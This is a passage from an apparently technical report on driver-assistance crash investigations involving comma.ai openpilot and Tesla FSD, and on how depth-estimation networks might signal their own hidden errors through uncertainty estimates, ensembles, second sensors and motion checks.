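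It isn't certain that openpilot was driving in all five crashes. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) describes the system as powered on or engaged in all of them, but Lambert reports that NHTSA has confirmed this for "multiple crashes". 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese article on the company, points out that a device can also be on without controlling the car. On some models openpilot only steers, and the factory cruise control controls following distance and braking.

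*NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) mentions early reports from owners that openpilot relied on the radar in Rivian cars to keep its distance, though Castillo had not verified whether current versions still do. Reliance on radar would change which system investigators should examine. Makers of radar-based cruise control have often programmed it to discount stationary objects, because road signs and bridges also reflect radar and would otherwise cause needless braking. If such a rule let a car run into a stopped vehicle, the cause would be an engineered assumption, as in Tempe, though the crash would look the same from outside.

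The limits on braking offer yet another explanation. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report on the investigation, cites comma.ai's statement that openpilot restricts how hard it can slow the car. The distance needed to stop from speed $v$ at constant deceleration $a$ is

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

For example, a car at 108 km/h (30 m/s) needs 56 m to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 m/s², but 129 m if it brakes at 3.5 m/s². A system limited to the gentler braking could hit a stopped car that it first saw 100 m ahead, even if it estimated the distance perfectly.

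The fatal crash with the most public detail happened in Louisiana in February 2026. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, killing two back-seat passengers. According to IT之家, the device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers. Comma.ai's crash report, which Lambert found in NHTSA's public data, also attributes the software to a third party. Any learned assumption found by examining this crash therefore might not apply to the version that comma.ai distributes.

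The company had not responded to a request for comment when the report appeared, but its website warns that stopped vehicles in the lane can affect openpilot's performance and that drivers must be able to take over immediately. The weakness is therefore known, though that doesn't explain its cause.

A learned assumption could have contributed to these crashes, but the public evidence neither shows that one did nor gives a specific reason to suspect it. If the device's records show the stopped car at the right distance and speed, investigators should look at the braking limits or the control software. If the car is missing from the records or appears to be moving, they could edit the recorded video so that the car moves and nothing else changes, then run the original and edited videos through the same software version. If the software estimates a different distance when the car is moving,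 that would be evidence of the expectation described above.

Such records may not exist for every crash. After investigating two crashes in which Fords with partial automation hit stationary vehicles, the NTSB (2026) criticised the lack of federal requirements for data recording and said that manufacturers were not sufficiently aware of crashes involving these systems. It also cited alcohol-impaired driving and the limits of driver monitoring, so several causes can combine in crashes that look alike.

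### Tesla cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns a different failure, in which a system does not detect that it can no longer see properly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD now depends on cameras alone. The company added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

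In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the agency had counted nine crashes and moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains the decision. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the agency is examining six more crashes that may be related.

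In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact, or both. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 31 m every second and needs nearly 60 m to stop under hard braking. A warning one second before impact would therefore be too late even for a driver who braked instantly.

Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This is the clearest official evidence of silent failure among the road cases. The car kept driving as usual without an adequate view of the road, and the driver had little or no sign of the problem.

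A hidden prior may not have been responsible for the crashes. Fog and glare remove information from an image, so a camera system can fail to detect a car without relying on any shortcut. Fog could also mislead a network that uses aerial perspective as a distance cue, because a nearby car that looks pale would seem farther away. This is a hypothesis, and NHTSA doesn't attribute any of the crashes to such a cue in its documents.

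A learned assumption is more plausible in the part of the system that is supposed to warn of impaired vision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July 2026 letter to Tesla, asks about two versions of this part, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, it requests the size of the training, validation and test sets and the number of examples in each that represent fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks for the threshold above which the software decides that vision is impaired, and for ten random training examples of each condition that triggers it.

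With these questions, NHTSA treats the alarm as a classifier that learned from examples. If it learned mainly from cameras blocked by dirt, it might recognise a dark patch on the lens but not the even loss of contrast in fog. It would still score well on a test set with the same mixture of examples. The number of fog examples in the test set, which NHTSA requested, would help show whether that happened. The questions suggest that the agency thinks gaps in the training data are worth checking for, but they don't establish that any exist.

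The threshold could cause missed warnings even with good training data. In a hypothetical 100,000 minutes of driving, vision is seriously impaired in 100 of them.

| Threshold | Impaired minutes missed | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 999 | 99.0% |
| High | 40 | 100 | 99.9% |

Raising the threshold makes the system more accurate on average and much less annoying, but it misses four times as many of the minutes it should detect. NHTSA asks Tesla to describe every change it made to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to say whether the rate of missed detections changed as a result. If engineers set the threshold too high, the fault would lie in that decision, not in a regularity the network had learned.

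The driver also has to notice the alert that follows a correct detection. According to the letter, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. The agency wants to know why, and how Tesla expected the changes to affect drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. A driver who overlooked a silent yellow alert could report that the car gave no warning, although the network had worked as intended. Recordings of the alerts and their timing should show whether the car gave a warning that the driver missed or gave none.

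### Tesla's position

Tesla began to develop an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is modest support for the update. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and updated versions. In March the agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

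Tesla has also described a more basic remedy, a method called direct photon counting. NHTSA cites a 2025 earnings call in which the company said this method eliminates the loss of performance from glare. In the July letter, the agency asks for test results and for Tesla's assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash. Even if it works well against glare, it might not help in fog, where droplets scatter light before it reaches the camera.

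Tesla's public statements are more confident than the agency's findings. The letter quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and cites a company post claiming that it can drive in whiteout conditions. In a footnote on its website, however, Tesla requires active supervision and says that FSD does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each of its claims matches what the system can do in tests and in use.

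Tesla's fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, according to one of the quoted posts, so it will certainly encounter conditions that a test set of a few hundred images would miss. But an encounter helps only if someone recognises it as an exception, labels it and gives it enough weight in training, so mileage alone doesn't support the post's conclusion that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare". Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes that this could have led to under-reporting. If crashes can be missing from the company's records, many near misses in fog probably are too.

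The same gap makes it impossible to calculate the system's failure rate from nine crashes. That would require a full count of failures and the distance driven in comparable conditions. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage with FSD engaged, but this would not separate out the miles driven in fog or glare. A low number of reported crashes could mean that the system copes well, that drivers usually take over in time, or that few people use it in poor visibility.

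Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone isn't evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded, though it is suggestive, and radar does penetrate fog better than a camera does. Outsiders may not be able to check soon, because the July letter allows Tesla to request confidential treatment for its answers and file redacted versions for the public.

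Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter and could ask for more time. The failures are so far only compatible with a learned assumption, and Tesla's data could help test whether one caused them. Engineers could take recordings from clear days and add fog in small steps, leaving the road and the traffic unchanged. They could then note the fog density at which FSD stops detecting the car ahead and the density at which the degradation detector responds. If the detector responds only in denser fog, the car drives on between those two densities without adequate visibility or a warning. Repeating the test with glare, dust and a dirty lens would show whether the detector had learned to recognise impaired vision in general or only the forms common in its training data.

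## Whether a model's own uncertainty gives warning

When a car hangs from a tow truck on a clear day, nothing is wrong with the image, so a detector for fog or glare would not help and a warning would have to come from the depth estimate itself. Many depth networks can output an uncertainty for each pixel, and a car using one could slow down when the uncertainty is high. But the network learns the uncertainty from the same images as the distances, so its uncertainty can be lowest where its assumption has failed.

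### Noise, disagreement and shared error

Suppose researchers train many networks in the same way and use each to estimate the distance to one object. Let $f$ be the true distance, $\hat f$ one network's estimate and $\bar f$ the average estimate. A measurement $y$ of the true distance has random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat f) + (\bar f - f)^2.$$

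The noise $\sigma^2$ remains no matter how much data the networks train on. The variance $\mathrm{Var}(\hat f)$ measures how much the networks disagree. The last term is the bias, the error they all share.

*Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) points out that the usual methods estimate only noise and disagreement. Calculating the shared error requires the true distance, which a system in use doesn't have.

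The object in the earlier worked example is 20 m away and raised by 0.5 m. Five networks that assume it rests on the ground estimate its distance as 28.2, 28.4, 28.7, 28.8 and 28.9 m. Their average is 28.6 m and their standard deviation is 0.29 m, but the error is 8.6 m, about 30 times as large. Disagreement among the networks accounts for only about 0.1% of the average squared error. Even if each network also predicted noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, a range of two standard deviations either side of the average would run from 25.5 to 31.7 m and exclude the true distance.

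If the last network used the size rule and answered 20 m, the standard deviation would rise to 3.8 m. Disagreement among the networks can therefore give a warning, but only if they depend on different cues.

### How depth networks estimate uncertainty

A network can predict a variance $s^2$ along with each distance $\mu$. For a measured distance $y$, training minimises

$$L = \tfrac12\left(\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{s^2} + \log s^2\right).$$

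A larger $s^2$ reduces the penalty for an error, but the logarithm raises the loss if the network predicts a large variance everywhere. For a given error, the loss is smallest when $s^2$ equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict the typical size of its errors on similar training images. If the network confuses a raised car with an ordinary car at 28.7 m, it will probably predict the ordinary car's uncertainty too.

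Other methods compare several estimates. An ensemble gets them from separately trained networks, Monte Carlo dropout from running one network repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off, and a sub-ensemble from several output stages that share most of one network.

Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (*A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, 2025) added five such methods to Depth Anything V2. They adapted the model separately to indoor scenes (NYU Depth V2), streets (Cityscapes) and household objects (HOPE). Only HOPE has a large planned difference between training and testing, because its training images are rendered and its test images are real. They marked the more uncertain half of the pixels in each image. Marking half the pixels at random would catch about 50% of the wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of wrong pixels that each method caught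 with the largest version of the model.

| Method | Indoor | Streets | Household objects, rendered to real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | 91.2 | 62.0 | 60.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 79.8 | 58.4 | 58.0 |
| Sub-ensemble | 73.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Flipped copies of the image | 59.8 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| Learned confidence | 26.8 | 48.8 | 42.6 |

After the change from rendered to real images, the best method was only 11 points better than chance. The change may not be the only reason for this weak result, because the street results are similar without it. Even in the good indoor result, over 90% of the marked pixels must have been false alarms, because about 96% of the indoor pixels were accurate.

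In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) trained depth-estimation networks on NYU Depth V2 and tested them on 100 video sequences from ScanNet, another indoor dataset. For each pixel, they used the network's own uncertainty to calculate the probability that the true depth was within 25% of the estimate. They then compared these probabilities with how often the true depth was within that range. The average gap was 17 percentage points for an ensemble of ten networks, which needed ten runs per image, and 24 points for both dropout and predicted variance.

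Outdoors, where the indoor networks had almost no accurate pixels, an ensemble's uncertainty should have been very high, but it stayed comparatively low. A raised car in an otherwise normal street is a much smaller change than a move outdoors, so uncertainty may not give warning of it either.

### Why ensembles repeat the same mistake

Members of an ensemble usually train on the same images and differ only in random choices such as their starting weights. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes experiments on data built with one simple but unreliable cue and several that were more complicated but more reliable. Independently trained networks all relied on the simple cue and misclassified the same examples. When the data contained several equally simple cues, different networks chose different ones, and combining the networks helped.

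Disagreement between models can be more informative when they are trained on different data. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports a test in which image classifiers were wrong about 68% of the time. Pairs of classifiers trained on different data disagreed on 70% of images, close to the error rate. Pairs that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 59%, so their disagreement understated the error. But if every available image shows cars on the ground, every training set drawn from those images will have the same limitation.

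Jiménez and colleagues likewise argue that an ordinary ensemble captures the effect of random training choices but not the effect of drawing a different dataset. But *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found in experiments that random training choices appear to cause most of the model uncertainty it measures. Ensembles may therefore often miss only a small part of that uncertainty. Even measuring both effects, however, would not reveal an error that all the models share.

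Disagreement among ensemble members is not a dependable sign of unfamiliar images either. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that, for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the idea that members disagree more on unfamiliar images is not a sound basis for detecting them. The ensembles still detected such images better than single networks did. The paper attributes this to members making different detection errors that partly cancel out.

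Repeated runs of a vision-language model can also agree on a wrong answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models three times each on a path-following task whose answer is a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Combining different models may not solve this problem. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positively correlated errors among different image classifiers, and Kubota and Fukiage found that accurate depth models make errors similar to one another's.

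*Agree to Disagree* (2022) proposes training the networks in an ensemble to make the same predictions on ordinary data but different ones on unfamiliar data. For depth, this could produce one network that relies on where an object meets the ground and another that relies on its apparent size, if the unfamiliar images included raised objects. Without such images, the networks could differ in some other way and still all assume that objects touch the ground.

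### Two valid depths behind one number

In the tow-truck case, the network's single answer is wrong. When a camera looks through a window, the depth of the glass and the depth of the room behind it are both valid answers, but a network that outputs one depth per pixel can give only one of them. In *One Scene, Two Depths*, Xu, Xue and colleagues measured which of the two current models output.

Researchers marked two points in each of 3,161 photographs of scenes with glass, then recorded which point was closer on the glass surface and which was closer in the background behind it. In 1,378 photographs, the two orders conflict, so one depth map can't match both. Depth Anything V2 (large) matched the glass in 65.3% of these cases, while its predecessor matched the background in 95.2%. A version of Depth Anything V2 for indoor scenes matched the glass in 69.6%, and one for outdoor scenes in only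 36.2%. Whether a model matches the glass or the background seems to depend partly on its training data, which makes this another hidden prior.

The researchers then changed the input without retraining the models. Their method, Laplacian Visual Prompting, adds up the four neighbours of each pixel and subtracts four times the pixel itself:

$$I' = I_{\text{up}} + I_{\text{down}} + I_{\text{left}} + I_{\text{right}} - 4I.$$

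The result is zero in uniform areas and large at edges and in fine detail. It was rescaled to the normal brightness range, and the same model was run on it. The table shows the models' responses to the 1,378 conflicting cases as percentages.

| Model | Matches glass, ordinary image | Matches glass, filtered image | Pair of maps matches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (large) | 65.3 | 15.9 | 52.2 |
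| DPT | 10.2 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Depth Pro | 67.6 | 46.2 | 31.1 |
| UniDepthV2 (large) | 27.3 | 27.1 | 13.6 |

Two random maps would match both orders about 25% of the time. Depth Anything V2 matched both 52.2% of the time, which is well above that but close to the 55% expected if its two maps were right independently of each other. The result shows that filtering often changes which surface's depth the model outputs, but not that the model had stored both depths for each image. Blurring had little effect, with only 4.5% of pairs matching both orders, so fine detail seems to matter.

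A difference between the two maps could serve as a warning. For Depth Anything V2, the published figures imply that the maps order the points differently in 55% of the conflicting cases and in about 6% of the other 1,783, so this warning would miss nearly half of the conflicts.

The method also fails on some textured transparent surfaces. Xu and colleagues needed labelled examples to decide which map represented which surface. They did not test other broken assumptions, so nobody knows whether filtering would reveal a second distance for a raised car.

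### A second sensor

A laser scanner measures distance directly, so it would put the raised object at 20 m and expose the error in the networks' estimate of 28.6 m. It can also reveal when a depth map has the wrong overall scale but still looks consistent. On the ETH3D images, Jiang and colleagues found that only 32.8% of Depth Pro's pixels were within 25% of the true depth before they corrected the scale, compared with 96.6% afterward.

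The system needs a tolerance because no two methods agree exactly. If the alarm allows a 25% difference, the ground rule's error stays within that tolerance until the object is 0.33 m off the ground. A smaller tolerance catches objects closer to the ground but produces more false alarms.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle that compares the objects found by a camera network and a laser-based network while driving. The paper demonstrates this in selected scenarios and gives no false-alarm rate. Both networks learned from examples, so they could share an assumption about which objects appear on roads, even though the laser-based network measures distance independently.

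A faulty sensor can raise an alarm, or it can make the depth map worse if the system uses its readings to correct the map. In one test, *The Multipath Blind Spot* (2026) measured an average depth error of 6.3% with clean range readings. Corrupting 10% of the readings raised the error to 8.1% with one type of corruption and to 14.5% with another.

Glass can cause a false alarm even when both sensors work properly, because ultrasound can measure the distance to a window while a laser passes through it and measures the distance to the room behind. A second camera also avoids the ground-contact assumption, though reflections and transparent surfaces can cause errors in stereo matching.

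Learned warnings based on laser scanner data can produce many false alarms too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) reports that its method, when set to catch 95% of unfamiliar points, also flags 40% of familiar ones.

### Motion between frames

A stationary object should stay in the same place when the camera moves. Sudhakar and colleagues check this by dividing each depth map into three-dimensional regions. They use the known camera movement to predict where earlier regions should appear in the new frame, match the regions that overlap there, and measure how far apart the matched regions are in space. A large distance adds to the uncertainty.

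On the 100 ScanNet sequences, the check made every method's uncertainty more accurate. It also saved energy for the ensemble and dropout, because they no longer needed ten runs per image. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, and the energy used per image to estimate uncertainty.

| Method | Gap alone | Gap with motion check | Energy alone | Energy with motion check |
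|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 17 | 12 | 1,857 mJ | 66 mJ |
| Dropout | 24 | 13 | 1,854 mJ | 61 mJ |
| Predicted variance | 24 | 13 | 10 mJ | 61 mJ |

The check can miss an error that is consistent between views, but the ground rule's error is not fully consistent. Suppose the camera moves 5 m towards the raised object. The true distance falls from 20 to 15 m, while the ground rule's estimate falls by 7.2 m, from 28.7 to 21.5 m. The extra 2.2 m makes the object seem to have moved towards the camera.

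The apparent movement is much smaller between consecutive video frames. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, it is only 0.2 m, which ordinary flicker in the depth map could hide. Comparing frames farther apart makes the error larger, but those frames share less of the scene, and Sudhakar and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as they skipped more frames.

The method assumes a static scene, so moving traffic, such as a vehicle approaching the camera, would cause false alarms unless the system accounted for it separately. Errors in the camera's estimated position also make the method less accurate. Sudhakar and colleagues report that the method corrected many overconfident errors but made some accurate estimates look too uncertain.

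Newer depth models could make this motion check less useful. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that processes video and produces depth maps that are more consistent over time. It also reports more accurate distances. But a model that smooths out the differences between frames without correcting a wrong distance removes the evidence the check needs.

### A known change of camera

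A system can also change the view in a known way and test whether the estimated distances change as they should. Flipping the image from left to right is the easiest such change, but it can't reveal the ground rule's error because the object's lower edge stays at the same height. Turning the image upside down changes that height, but it also puts the road at the top, so the test might give a warning for an ordinary car too. Landgraf and colleagues used both flips, which may help explain why the method did little better than chance indoors and worse than chance on streets.

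Two cameras at different heights would provide a more specific test. If each calculation uses the correct camera height, the ground rule gives a distance of 28.7 m to the raised object from a camera 1.65 m above the road and 26.9 m from one at 1.95 m. For an object on the ground, both give 20 m. The difference shows that the assumption is broken, but it is only 6%, and a small error in locating the horizon could produce the same difference.

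If the network assumes a camera height of 1.65 m, the higher camera makes it estimate that the object on the ground is 16.9 m away, and every ordinary car would set off the alarm. Rolling the camera by a known angle has a similar problem, because current models' accuracy varies with roll even for ordinary objects.

Alarms would also cluster at the edges of objects, where Nugent and colleagues found that many models blend the depths of an object and its background. This blending puts points in the empty space between them. A system could ignore pixels near edges to avoid these alarms, but it would then hardly check thin objects such as poles and chair legs.
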